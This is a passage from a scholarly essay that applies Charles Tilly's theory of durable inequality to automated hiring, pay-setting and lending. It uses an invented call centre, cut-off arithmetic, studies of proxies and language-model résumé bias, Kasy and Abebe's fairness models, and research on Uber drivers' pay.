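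Scores and other data about individuals can also be turned into categories. American credit scores are whole numbers from 300 to 850, so many people have the same score, and lenders often reduce the scores to a few labels such as "prime" and "subprime". Facebook used data on behaviour, such as the music people had liked, to estimate what it called their "multicultural affinity", and advertisers could use the estimate to choose an audience by ethnic background. After the news organisation ProPublica showed in 2016 that housing advertisers could do this, civil rights groups took legal action. Facebook settled in 2019 and removed the option for housing and other sensitive fields.

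Krippner and Hirschman accept the arithmetic but not the conclusion that classes and attributes are the same thing. Custom and regulation often stop organisations from converting one into the other. Insurers could already price individual risk factors at the start of the twentieth century but seldom did. Even insurers that now use machine learning tend to assign a driver to a conventional class first and then adjust the price slightly. Krippner and Hirschman also disagree with Brubaker, arguing that a score can create a class of its own. "Subprime borrowers" may have had nothing in common before lenders scored them, but they share the experience of being refused credit or paying more for it.

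An insurer's class uses categories that already exist in society, while a lender's class exists only because of the score. This is close to Tilly's distinction between exterior and interior categories. Brubaker is right that a score has no boundary, but many decisions need one, since a firm must either hire an applicant or not. His objection is stronger for decisions that can vary by small steps, such as setting an interest rate or a bonus.

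### Tilly's four arrangements

Tilly did not think that every organisation uses categories to distribute its rewards. As Wright explains, Tilly distinguished four arrangements, according to whether an organisation has interior categories, exterior categories, both or neither.

| Arrangement | Categories in use | At the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | Pay rises step by step with each worker's results |
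| Local frontier | Interior only | Supervisors earn more than operators, and both groups are equally common in each job |
| Imported frontier | Exterior only | Everyone has the same job, but A workers earn more |
| Reinforced inequality | Interior matched to exterior | Supervisors come from A and operators from B |

Tilly expected organisations to move towards reinforced inequality because it took the fewest resources to keep a given amount of inequality stable. He considered gradients the least stable because people leave or get into small conflicts unless they have strong reasons to put up with injustice now in the hope of rewards later. Wright found this plausible in many settings, but saw no reason for the same ranking to hold for every culture and technology.

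Tilly also made an exception for cases where gradients or local frontiers already extract value efficiently. In those cases, he wrote, those in control of the crucial resources "rarely incorporate exterior categories", because they would gain little by doing so. If cheap scoring makes gradients efficient, his theory predicts that organisations will make less use of exterior categories such as race or sex.

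Scoring individuals removes one reason for using categories. Economists describe some discrimination as statistical, meaning that an employer who finds it too expensive to assess each applicant relies on the average for the applicant's group. Wright pointed out that if this were the main cause of unequal hiring, cheaper information about individuals would reduce the inequality, and free information would eliminate it. He expected cheaper information to have only a minor effect. Tilly rejected the statistical explanation because it reduced a collective process to one employer's beliefs, but Wright thought evidence should settle the matter.

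Tilly was concerned with the difficulty of keeping people in unequal positions as well as the cost of information, and categories helped with both. The call centre can score applicants on a gradient with little trouble, because those it rejects go home. Workers whose pay depends on a daily score sit next to each other and can compare results, and some of them will complain or leave. Cheap scoring therefore seems more likely to meet Tilly's condition for applicants and borrowers than for existing staff.

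Brubaker suggests that where most people regard open exclusion as illegitimate, matching jobs closely to exterior categories can make inequality less stable, while a looser match can help to justify it. That would reverse Tilly's ranking. If so, an employer who wanted a secure hierarchy would prefer a score that appears neutral to a rule that everyone recognises as discrimination.

But the exception covers only categories that an organisation brings in. Applicants arrive with schooling, addresses and work histories that differ between the groups because other organisations have treated the groups differently. A firm that sets a cutoff score may therefore end up with something like reinforced inequality even though nobody there chose it. This fits Tilly's typology only loosely, because the groups differ in their chances of passing the cutoff rather than falling entirely on opposite sides of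 it.

### Queues and conversations

Tilly described the checkpoint that sorts people one by one as a queue, and contrasted it with a conversation, in which the parties draw on their past dealings, improvise and try to influence each other. A conversation changes their relationship and often leaves one with more than the other. Tilly thought that inequality arises mostly through exchanges like this, for example between an employer and a worker, and that queues work only under unusual conditions.

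Tilly named four conditions. The organisation must select individuals instead of taking in whole groups, and it must monitor them centrally instead of at many different points of entry. The selection criteria must be crisp and visible, and there must be relatively extensive divisions among both the candidates and the positions. Tilly observed that these conditions were common in twentieth-century firms but had rarely appeared together in history.

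An automated screen closely resembles Tilly's queue, though not in every respect. It meets the first two conditions better than most human recruiters could, because one model scores every file separately and in the same way. Its criteria are crisp, but applicants can seldom see them. It divides candidates as finely as its scores allow, while the call centre has only one kind of job to offer.

Automated screening is an awkward case for Tilly's theory. In his reply to critics, Tilly said that *Durable Inequality* took great pains to reject explanations in which individuals with varying attributes pass through selection points and end up in unequal positions. That fairly describes an automated screen. But Tilly never denied that such queues exist. A knack for the forerunners of American college entrance tests had helped him become the first in his large, recently immigrant family to attend college.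 He considered queues one of several ways in which exploitation and opportunity hoarding take effect.

At the call centre, much of what decides an applicant's chances happens away from the checkpoint. A friend on the staff may have mentioned the vacancy and explained what to put on the form. Past workers who performed well did so partly because colleagues answered their questions and a supervisor assigned them manageable calls, so their records also reflect help from others. The ideal data fix ensures that the label "good" is true of those workers, but it does not remove the effect of that help.

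### What a cut-off does to a small difference

Suppose that applicants' scores are accurate and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each group. Both groups have the same standard deviation, a measure of spread, but group B's average score is half a standard deviation lower than group A's. (About two thirds of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its average.) This difference is modest. Group membership accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores if the groups are equally large, and a randomly chosen B applicant will outscore a randomly chosen A applicant 36% of the time.

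If the cut-off lies *c* standard deviations above A's average, it lies *c* + 0.5 above B's. The shares selected are

A: 1 − Φ(c)

B: 1 − Φ(c + 0.5)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above its average. A negative *c* means that the cut-off is below A's average. Here are the results for four cut-offs:

| Cut-off, relative to A's average | A selected | B selected | Impact ratio |
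|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.27 |
| 1 above | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.42 |
| At the average | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| 1 below | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 |

With 500 applicants from each group, a cut-off one standard deviation above A's average selects about 79 from A and 33 from B. Moving the cut-off to one standard deviation below that average, without changing the data, the model or any applicant's score, raises the ratio of B's selection rate to A's from 0.42 to 0.82, just above the four-fifths warning level. This ratio understates the remaining gap, because the lower cut-off still rejects 30.9% of B and 15.9% of A.

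Brubaker also observes that differences between groups can be much smaller than differences within them and still lead to very unequal representation in the best and worst positions, because the distributions overlap much less at their ends. This weakens the contrast he later drew between scores and categories. Even if scores differ only by degree, a selective employer who uses them can end up with few B workers. American credit scores show that accurate prediction does not prevent this. According to Fourcade and Healy, adding race to lenders' models would not improve their predictions of who repays, yet the scores still tend to differ strongly by race.

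A cut-off cannot create a gap between groups whose scores have the same distribution. After the ideal data fix, the call centre knows that half of each group can do the job, but this guarantees an impact ratio of 1 at every cut-off only if the features predict ability equally well in both groups. Suppose that the entry test resembles exams at A's schools and predicts ability less well for people who attended other schools. The model will then predict B applicants' ability with less certainty and give them scores closer to the average.

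If B's scores have the same average as A's but only 0.8 times the spread, a cut-off one of A's standard deviations above the average selects 15.9% of A and 10.6% of B. The impact ratio is 0.67, although every label is true and the groups are equally able. A cut-off the same distance below the average favours B, selecting 84.1% of A and 89.4% of B. If the test is the problem, more records would not help. The firm would need a better test or a different cut-off, and both are decisions about how it selects people.

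### Proxies

When a model does not use group membership, any gap in its scores must come from features that differ between the groups. Sharma's (2026) paper on lending, *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, defines a feature's proxy capacity as how well one can recreate group membership from it. A simple proxy is a single feature, such as address, while a complex proxy is a combination of features that reveal membership only together.

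Average measures of association can miss simple proxies. Suppose that most districts near the call centre are mixed, but one small district is home only to B applicants. Address is then a poor guide to group membership overall, yet it identifies everyone in that district with certainty, and a flexible model can treat them differently. Sharma therefore looks for the most revealing value of a feature and adjusts for the size of the group:

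odds of membership, given the value = strength of evidence × odds of membership overall

The groups at the call centre are equally large, so the overall odds that an applicant belongs to B are 1 to 1. In a district where 95% of applicants belong to B, the odds are 19 to 1, so the strength of the evidence is 19. If a group makes up only 3% of all applicants, a district that gives equally strong evidence of membership would have 37% of its applicants from that group. A lender that looked only for features where one group's share is 95% would miss most proxies for small minorities.

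A test like this cannot determine which proxies are acceptable. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, notes that practitioners have agreed to accept credit scores even though they clearly differ between groups, and suggests using such features as reference points for how strong a proxy may be. In Tilly's terms, the organisation is choosing which traces of exterior categories to allow.

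Language models are well suited to picking up complex proxies because they read a whole document at once. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this with 100 job descriptions from Singapore. They generated one neutral résumé for each job and made 40 variants of each, differing only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end. The variants gave no names, but these details suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. The researchers then asked 18 language models to identify each applicant's ethnicity and gender and to judge the applicants in two simulated hiring tasks.

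The researchers measured identification with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for both finding the members of a group and not mistaking others for them. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. Further tests with one model, Gemini 3 Flash, showed that ethnicity depended almost entirely on the languages. For gender it needed a combination:

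| Information in the résumé | F1 score for gender |
|---|---|
| Languages only | 0.474 |
| Activities added | 0.774 |
| Volunteering added | 0.861 |
| Hobbies added | 0.980 |

The hiring judgements also differed, with an average gap of 6 to 7 percentage points between the best- and worst-treated groups. Chinese men most often ranked highest, while Malay and Indian applicants tended to rank lowest. The ranking was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, even though some hobbies might be relevant to particular jobs, as a robotics club could suggest technical interest. When only the language listed differed, all four models tested chose the Chinese version most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

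Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotyped details, so their results show how models respond to obvious cues and do not measure discrimination in real hiring. Thirty-two human volunteers identified the groups about as well as the models did. Proxies can be weaker in other data. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender remained easy to recover from anonymised German résumés written by language models, but ethnicity did not. Chat logs may be a more natural test than invented résumés. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a language model that read logs without explicit self-descriptions scored 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, well above guessing the most common group but far from perfect.

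A model may be able to identify a group without using this information to reach a decision. It might simply favour certain hobbies. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) provides some evidence for a causal link. The study compared conversations with and without indirect demographic cues in five models and found an internal signal that tracked changes in the models' recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the signal for a cue could suppress the cue's influence, often more effectively than instructing the model to ignore demographics. The study examined recommendations to users, not hiring decisions, but its findings suggest that at least some models represent such cues internally and act on them.

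After the ideal data fix, proxies matter much less in the call centre's own model. If the labels are true and address is unrelated to ability, training does not lead the model to use address, however well address predicts group membership. But if a firm screens résumés with a general language model, correcting the firm's personnel files would not change the associations that the model learned from a vast amount of text before the firm used it. An ideal fix would have to cover that text too, and most of it has no outcome that a label could record correctly or incorrectly.

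## Exploitation and the objective a system serves

So far the invented call centre has only decided whom to hire. Exploitation, the first of Tilly's mechanisms, can arise when it also decides what to pay. Suppose the firm has corrected the managers' old marks, so every record is true, and has won a contract that needs 500 operators. It hires every able applicant, 250 from each group, and each does work worth $100 a day.

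The best outside offer averages $80 a day for A workers and $60 for B workers, perhaps because fewer employers operate near B's district or because other employers prefer A workers. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that every worker's outside offer equals the group's average.

If the firm can advertise only one wage, it has to pay everyone $80, since it would lose the A workers at anything less. It keeps $20 a day from each operator's work. Now suppose it buys a model that predicts the lowest wage each applicant would accept, using features such as address and previous pay. The more the model can tell, the less the firm pays B workers:

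| What the model can predict | A's average pay | B's average pay | Firm keeps per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so one wage for all | $80 | $80 | $10,000 |
| The outside offers of half the B workers | $80 | $70 | $12,500 |
| Every worker's outside offer | $80 | $60 | $15,000 |

The firm selects half of each group in every row, so the impact ratio is always 1. No record is false, and nobody at the firm needs to think badly of B workers. When the firm could not tell which workers would accept $60, they were protected from lower offers. Better data remove that protection, so the pay gap widens.

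The result depends on the number of vacancies and on limited competition. With only 250 vacancies, the firm would advertise $60 and fill them all with B workers, so a single wage does not guarantee B workers a good one. Competition could close the gap, because a rival that knew how productive B workers are could offer $61 and still keep $39, and another could then offer $62. The gap lasts only if something prevents this, such as long journeys to other employers or rivals' inability to recognise able B workers.

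The $20 difference also came from outside the call centre, in the wider labour market, and a single wage had kept it out of the firm. A rule requiring one wage for one job would keep it out again. The ideal data fix would not, because B's alternatives really are poorer and an accurate model will learn that.

### Whose effort, and who keeps the surplus

At the call centre, the client's contract, the phones and the building are the resource that Tilly's definition requires. The firm controls these, the operators supply the effort, and the firm keeps the surplus of $20 or $40 a day per operator.

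The surplus is hard to establish. Exploited people, in Tilly's words as quoted by Wright, do not receive the "full value added by that effort", and not all of the $100 comes from effort. If the phones and the building cost $20 per operator per day, an operator paid $80 receives all the value that the work added. By that calculation, the firm exploits only the B workers whom it pays $60. Economists have long disagreed about how to divide value between people and equipment. An increase in exploitation is easier to show, because a firm that pays less for the same work with the same equipment must be keeping more.

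Applied strictly, the definition covers fewer automated systems than the everyday word would:

| System | Resource and who controls it | Effort enlisted | Where the surplus goes | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-setting and task allocation on a ride-hailing app | Access to passengers; the platform | Driving and waiting | The platform keeps the fare minus the driver's pay | Yes |
| Shift scheduling in a shop | The shop and its hours of work; the employer | Working and staying available | The employer avoids paying for quiet hours | Yes, if staff stay available unpaid |
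| Expensive consumer loan | Money; the lender | None that the lender organises | The lender keeps the interest | Loosely |
| Refused welfare claim | Public funds; the state | None | There is none, though the state spends less | No |

A borrower usually pays interest out of wages earned elsewhere, so the lender benefits from the borrower's work without enlisting it. Lending comes closer to exploitation in Tilly's sense when the loan buys the tools of the borrower's work, as when a platform finances a driver's car and deducts the repayments from fares.

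A ride-hailing platform would have nothing to sell without drivers, but a welfare office would lose nothing if a claimant disappeared, even though a wrongly refused claim can do more harm than a low wage. Wright makes a similar distinction in his own work on class, between exploitation and "nonexploitative economic oppression", and considers the second almost identical to Tilly's opportunity hoarding. Exploitation can therefore explain gaps in pay, hours and working conditions, but it explains little about most gaps in credit, welfare or policing.

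### Why the system can pass a fairness audit

Many statistical tests of fairness would find nothing wrong at the call centre. A short model by Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, helps to explain why. A decision-maker, such as an employer, a court or a school, chooses *W* = 1 (hire, for example) or *W* = 0 for each person. *M* is the person's "merit", meaning whatever the decision-maker cares about, and *c* is the cost of choosing 1. The decision-maker tries to make the average of

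W × (M − c)

as large as possible. Since it can't observe merit in advance, it predicts merit from a person's features, *X*. If m(X) is the average merit of people with those features, its best rule is to choose *W* = 1 whenever m(X) is greater than *c*.

The test of fairness is predictive parity, which requires that the people chosen from each group have the same average merit. Suppose merit is either 0 or 1, prediction is perfect, and nothing restricts the decision-maker. Then everyone it chooses has a merit of 1, so the average is 1 in both groups and the system is fair by this test, however many people it chooses from each.

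In the version of the call centre example with poorer schools for B, only 175 of the 500 B applicants are able to do the job. Suppose an able worker is worth 1 to the firm, an unable one 0, and each hire costs 0.3. If the firm knows only each applicant's group, it hires all 1,000, because the average merit of both groups (0.5 and 0.35) exceeds the cost. This fails predictive parity, since the A workers it hires are better on average. If the firm can predict perfectly who is able, it hires 250 from A and 175 from B. This satisfies predictive parity but lowers the impact ratio from 1 to 0.70. Kasy and Abebe give a general version of this example, in which better prediction makes a system fairer by that test and its results more unequal.

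In another of their examples, half of each group has merit, and members of one group start with an advantage worth as much as the job. A subsidy leads the employer to hire everyone from the disadvantaged group but only those with merit from the other. When the subsidy ends, the employer hires on merit alone, and the gap between the groups' average outcomes doubles from 0.5 to 1 times the value of the job. The employer still passes the test of fairness because the test covers only the hiring decision, not what people had before it.

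The assumptions are strong, and perfect prediction is the least realistic. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, relaxes it by proving that a system whose profits are close to the maximum is also close to fair by several definitions. However, such a system can still misjudge a sizeable share of a small group. If the call centre misjudges 20 of its 1,000 applicants, and all 20 are among the 175 able B applicants, it overlooks 11% of the able people in B and none in A.

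The result also holds only if merit is all or nothing. In a third example from Kasy and Abebe, merit comes in degrees, and a profit-maximising employer hires everyone above the same threshold. The average merit of those hired is 2 in one group and 1.5 in the other, so the system fails to achieve parity. When a reform requires parity, the employer complies by rejecting the weaker half of the second group, whom it would have hired before. This equalises the averages but increases inequality among individuals.

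Real data give a mixed picture. Kasy and Abebe used records of COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, to estimate average days in jail under three sets of scores:

| Scores | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point lower for Black defendants, one higher for white | 49.1 | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Unchanged | 53.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 65.9 | 42.9 | 23.0 |

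Kasy and Abebe conclude that inequality between and within the groups increases as the scores become fairer. This holds for the first step, but perfect prediction left the gap between the groups almost unchanged, while lengthening jail time for both groups and widening the spread among all defendants. The estimates also assume that the recorded features capture everything that affects both the score and the time in jail. The results therefore support the claim that a gap can persist under accurate prediction more strongly than the claim that accuracy widens it.

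Kasy lists mismeasured outcomes and unrepresentative records among the reasons a profit-seeking employer might still fail a fairness test. The ideal data fix removes similar faults, so it makes the employer more likely to pass. The impact ratio is one of the few measures that ignore merit, and it would flag the firm that hires 250 and 175. Neither it nor predictive parity would flag the firm that pays B workers $60, because both measures cover only who gets the job. In Kasy's model every worker receives the same wage, so his argument concerns selection and does not by itself demonstrate exploitation.

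Kasy uses an invented case to show how much the definition of merit can conceal. A company promotes the employees it expects to add most to profits. Its model passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives, which could limit their availability outside regular hours. An economist testifies that this is not discrimination, since the model maximises profits as intended.

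Kasy and Abebe therefore ask who gets to choose the objective. They suggest inferring the value implicit in a decision rule for each person's gains. Suppose a $10 training place would raise one applicant's income by $40 and another's by $20. An organisation that accepts only the second applicant acts as if an extra dollar for that person were worth at least twice as much as an extra dollar for the first.

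The choice of objective can also favour a disadvantaged group. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) makes reducing a gap between groups the objective. One example is an employer that chooses which career fairs to attend so that women and men apply at similar rates. As with the health-care model that predicted cost instead of illness, the choice of objective can matter more than how well the model performs.

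### From target to offer

A call centre that automates pay offers might choose to predict the chance that a worker will accept a given offer. The labels would be past acceptances and refusals, which are almost certain to be true because they record what workers did, not what a manager thought of them. The features might include address, previous pay and the offers a worker has accepted before.

The trained model estimates the chance of acceptance at each level of pay. A second program then compares the possible offers:

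expected surplus = chance of acceptance × (value of the work − pay)

With invented chances of acceptance, and work worth $100, the comparison looks like this:

| Offer | A worker accepts | Expected surplus | B worker accepts | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 95% | $19.00 | 98% | $19.60 |
| $60 | 10% | $4.00 | 90% | $36.00 |

The system offers $80 to the A worker and $60 to the B worker, and each sees only their own offer. When the B worker accepts, the system records another true label, which confirms that $60 is enough. B workers could change this by refusing together. If fewer than 49% of them accepted $60, the firm would do better to offer $80 again. But to organise a refusal, they would have to know what other people are paid.

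Platforms seldom publish their formulas, so outsiders can't tell how closely any of them resembles this one. A driver interviewed for *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) believed that two drivers would get different offers for similar work. Others thought that logging off to work for a rival app sent them to the back of the queue, and some accepted trips they considered unsafe because they feared the algorithm would penalize refusals. The interviews can't establish whether the algorithm works in these ways.

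### What studies of ride-hailing pay have found

Uber used to price trips in the United Kingdom by distance and duration, and took a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which lets the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary independently. Both depend on the place, the time, the probability that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber has not disclosed. Drivers can't see what the passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

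Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, got around this by using data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Through Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that represents gig workers, 258 drivers shared records of more than 1.5 million trips. The pay figures in the table are adjusted for inflation and are before fuel, insurance and maintenance costs.

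| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay per hour, counting time spent waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's pay per hour, not counting waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The surplus, which is the revenue Uber receives for an hour's driving minus what it pays the driver, rose by 38% although Uber's mean share of a fare did not change. This is possible because Uber now takes a larger share of expensive fares. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, whereas a flat 25% would give it £12.50. Uber's statement that its average share has been stable can therefore be true even though it keeps more of the money.

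Uber pays drivers for the trip and the journey to the pick-up but not for waiting, so extra drivers make cars more available to passengers without adding to its wage bill. In most months after 2022, the drivers in the study spent more time waiting for the next job than carrying passengers.

Drivers' experience also became less useful. Binns and colleagues trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 of its features. Models trained on 2022 data failed completely on 2023 trips, while those trained on 2023 trips did well. Pay still followed a pattern, but veteran drivers could no longer rely on the pattern they had learned.

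The study has limits. Drivers who ask Worker Info Exchange for help may be less happy with Uber than most, and the 258 drivers studied are a tiny share of the some 100,000 in the country. The researchers also could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand or in the number of drivers. The surplus is not profit, because Uber has other costs.

The American evidence is more dramatic but weaker. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) describes an analysis by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School of 50,000 trips by three drivers in Florida and Texas. In Uber's early years, they kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar that passengers paid. After pay cuts in 2019, they kept about 60 cents. By 2026, according to Sellers, Uber was taking more than half in many US cities. Three drivers in two states are weak evidence for that claim, and Uber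 calculates its share differently, deducting insurance and third-party fees first.

Sherman also compared 100 almost identical trips by one driver on the same road. The insurance and operating costs that Uber reported for them ranged from $13.75 to $50. The day, the time and the type of service did not explain the variation, but reported costs were higher when the passenger paid more or the driver received less. Sellers concludes that the algorithm is pricing workers and not risk. The same pattern could appear if Uber recorded as costs part of what remained after paying the driver. Uber's explanation is that insurance has become more expensive, as Chemello (2026) reports in *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*.

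Worker Info Exchange International has brought a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. It alleges that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). In the United States, the Office of Senator Lee still treats it as an open question, in a 2026 letter, whether platforms have separated drivers' pay from passengers' fares.

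These studies are about the division of money between the platform and its drivers. Binns and colleagues did not compare drivers by race or sex, and 96% of their sample were men, but they found growing inequality among drivers. Of the 114 drivers with complete records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. Neither their hours nor their years of experience clearly distinguished the groups. This looks more like Brubaker's picture of individuals spread along a scale than Tilly's paired categories.

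The best evidence of a gap between groups comes from an older pay system. In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States and found that men earned roughly 7% more per hour than women. The pay formula did not use gender and left no room for negotiation. Cook and colleagues attributed a third of the gap to men's greater experience on the platform, half to their slightly faster driving, and the rest to where they drove. They found no sign that discrimination by customers contributed.

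No manager's opinion entered Uber's pay formula, so this case comes close to a real-world test of the ideal data fix, and a gap still formed. That gap differs from the one in the wage example. Uber paid women by the same formula as men, whereas the call centre pays B workers less for identical work because they have worse alternatives.

Some evidence on race concerns faulty records. According to *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (2024), a study of Chicago, customers' ratings can carry racial bias into drivers' earnings even if the pricing algorithm never uses race. The study leaves open whether this amounts to wage discrimination. Accurate ratings would remove this problem, so it does not show that exploitation survives a perfect correction of the data. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025), also on Chicago, found a widening gap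 between trip prices in the centre and airports and those in outlying areas. This would bear on race only if drivers of different racial groups worked in different areas.

Sophie Bernard's research on Uber drivers in London, Montréal and Paris comes closest to Tilly's own account. As summarised in the introduction to *Digital Labour in a Turbulent Era* (2026), Uber needs more drivers than it can usually employ because it has to meet peaks in demand. It attracts them with promises of independence and high pay, which appeal to people whom racial and social barriers have confined to the worst jobs. As competition among drivers grows, pay and conditions deteriorate, and they end up back where they started. An existing disadvantage supplies Uber's labour, much as B's low outside offers do at the call centre.

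Researchers have documented the parts of the wage example separately. There is fairly good evidence that a platform kept more of what drivers produced after it began to vary their pay, and good evidence of a gender gap under a neutral formula. No one has tested whether personalised pay widens gaps between groups by exploiting the fact that some have worse alternatives. A test would need trip-level pay data for drivers of known sex and race on comparable trips, and the platforms hold most of that data.

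### The labour behind a data fix

The ideal data fix assumes true labels, which somebody has to produce. To find the 75 able B workers whom managers marked "poor", the call centre would have to retest all 325 B workers with that mark. If a contractor charges $20 per test and pays its assessors $8 of that, the correction costs the firm $6,500, of which the assessors share $2,600. At a single wage of $80, the 75 extra able operators whom the corrected model can recognise bring the firm $1,500 a day, so it recovers the cost in less than a week. The assessors receive none of the later gains.

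This could be exploitation by Tilly's definition. The contractor controls access to a paying client, enlists the assessors' effort and keeps $12 per test, though it has to cover its own costs out of that. To produce categorical inequality as well, the assessors would have to come mainly from a disadvantaged group. A contractor looking for the cheapest assessors has a reason to recruit where outside offers are lowest, which in this example is B's district. B applicants would then get a fair chance of a job because other B workers, who had few alternatives, did the assessments for low pay.

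The same applies to people who label text and images for large models, often as small tasks sent out online. A platform that pays only for completed tasks can keep a large pool of people waiting at little cost, as Uber can with drivers. How much of this work is exploitative depends on what annotators earn, what clients pay, and how both vary by country, sex and race.

An organisation can reduce one inequality while relying on another, and a fairness audit of the finished model would cover only the one it reduced. This is no reason to leave false labels in place, since the firm could pay assessors more without making the labels less accurate.

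### Do exploiting organisations crowd out the others?

Tilly needed to explain why categorical inequality becomes common, not just why it is sometimes profitable. Wright identifies three steps in Tilly's explanation. Categorical inequality makes exploitation easier. Organisations that depend on exploitation to survive therefore tend to adopt categorical inequality. These organisations "tend to crowd out other types of organizations" because they deliver greater returns to the people who run them and spend part of those returns on maintaining themselves.

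Wright calls this a classic functional explanation. The first step describes an effect, and the other two use that effect to explain why the arrangement exists and spreads. He compares the last step to Darwinian selection because nobody has to intend the result. An organisation may arrive at the arrangement by trial and error and then outlast its competitors. Wright does not object to this form of argument, but he points out that Tilly rejected teleological reasoning, which critics often identify with functional explanation, while relying on something very like it. Such explanations also often leave the process that selects the solution unexplained.

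In his reply, Tilly accepted that his argument was functionalist, but only in a weak sense. Strong functionalism explains something by its benefits to a whole system, as in the claim that welfare institutions exist because they sustain capitalism. Tilly agreed that such arguments deserve their reputation for circularity. In the weak version, people try various means to achieve their aims and tend to keep those that work and also preserve the arrangements that let them continue, though they need not be fully aware of this. Tilly thought weak functionalist arguments were easy to disprove if they were wrong.

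Automated pay systems make part of this process unusually visible. A program that tries different offers and keeps the most profitable ones is literally trying means and retaining what works. Its logs would show when the call centre first offered a B worker $60 and why it continued. But the program does only half of what Tilly described, because its formula rewards it for finding offers that raise the surplus and not for preserving the firm's power over its workers. If $60 offers led B workers to organise, a program that used only today's acceptances would not account for that.

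The theory's prediction for personalised pay is also unclear. Such pay may fall under Tilly's exception for organisations that already extract a surplus efficiently without exterior categories such as race or sex. If so, firms that use it could drive out firms that openly divide their staff by category, and still pay one group less because its members have worse alternatives. Whether this would support Tilly depends on whether "categorical inequality" requires the firm to use the category or only requires a pay gap between categories.

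The growth of ride-hailing is consistent with the idea that organisations that rely on other people's effort beat the alternatives, but does not establish it. Uber displaced many traditional taxi services, and University of Maryland researchers found that such platforms remain more profitable than companies running driverless taxis, according to Maryland Smith's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026). But convenience, low prices or better matching of cars to passengers could explain Uber's success just as well, and the profitability comparison does not include data on groups of workers.

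A better test would follow similar firms in one trade, some adopting personalised pay and others keeping a fixed scale. Researchers would record the surplus per hour, the pay gap between groups doing the same work, and which firms grow or close. If Tilly's argument is right, the firms with personalised pay would keep more of the surplus, and those with wider group gaps would last longer. If the firms with personalised pay did better only because they matched workers to tasks more efficiently, and their success was unrelated to the pay gap, the crowding-out claim would fail for this technology. Exploitation could still occur in individual firms, but competition would not explain why it spread.

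## Opportunity hoarding and who gets into the data

Exploitation needs people inside the organisation. Opportunity hoarding, in which a network keeps a resource to itself, has more to do with applicants who never get in. In Mamaroneck the resource was plainly the landscape gardening trade. In an automated decision there are several candidates, which the table compares with the main conditions in Tilly's definition, as quoted in *Durable inequalities* (2012):

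| Candidate | Does it renew? | Can a network keep it to itself? | Does the network make it more valuable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job | Vacancies recur | Only if members influence who gets in | Yes, if colleagues help one another |
| A loan | Lenders can lend repaid money again | No, the lender decides | Rarely |
| A referral | Each new worker can refer others | Yes, only staff can give one | Yes, the referrer has a reason to help |
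| A track record | It grows with each job or loan | Partly, since only accepted people acquire one | Sometimes, if help improves it |
| The right writing tool | Software does not run out | Hardly, if anyone can buy it | Only through tips about which tool to use |

Job referrals fit opportunity hoarding best. They also support the network, because staff use them to bring in their friends. Loans fit worst, since existing borrowers do not choose who gets the next loan.

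### Referrals at the call centre

Suppose the invented call centre has corrected its managers' marks and has equally good files on past workers from both groups. It has 250 places to fill. Because replacing people is expensive, its model predicts which applicants will stay at least a year. As before, 500 people from each group apply, and 250 in each group could do the work.

The firm's 250 current workers include 200 from A and only 50 from B, because the old marks kept many B applicants out. Correcting the files did not change who works there. Each worker recommends one able friend from their own group, then answers the friend's questions and explains how the office runs. Referred workers therefore stay longer, and the benefit is the same in both groups:

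| Able applicants | Group A | Group B | Chance of staying a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Not referred | 50 | 200 | 60% |

The model learns this pattern accurately and ranks the referred applicants first. They fill all 250 places, so the firm selects 40% of A applicants and 10% of B applicants. The impact ratio is 0.25, lower than the 0.70 that the managers' prejudice produced, although no record is false.

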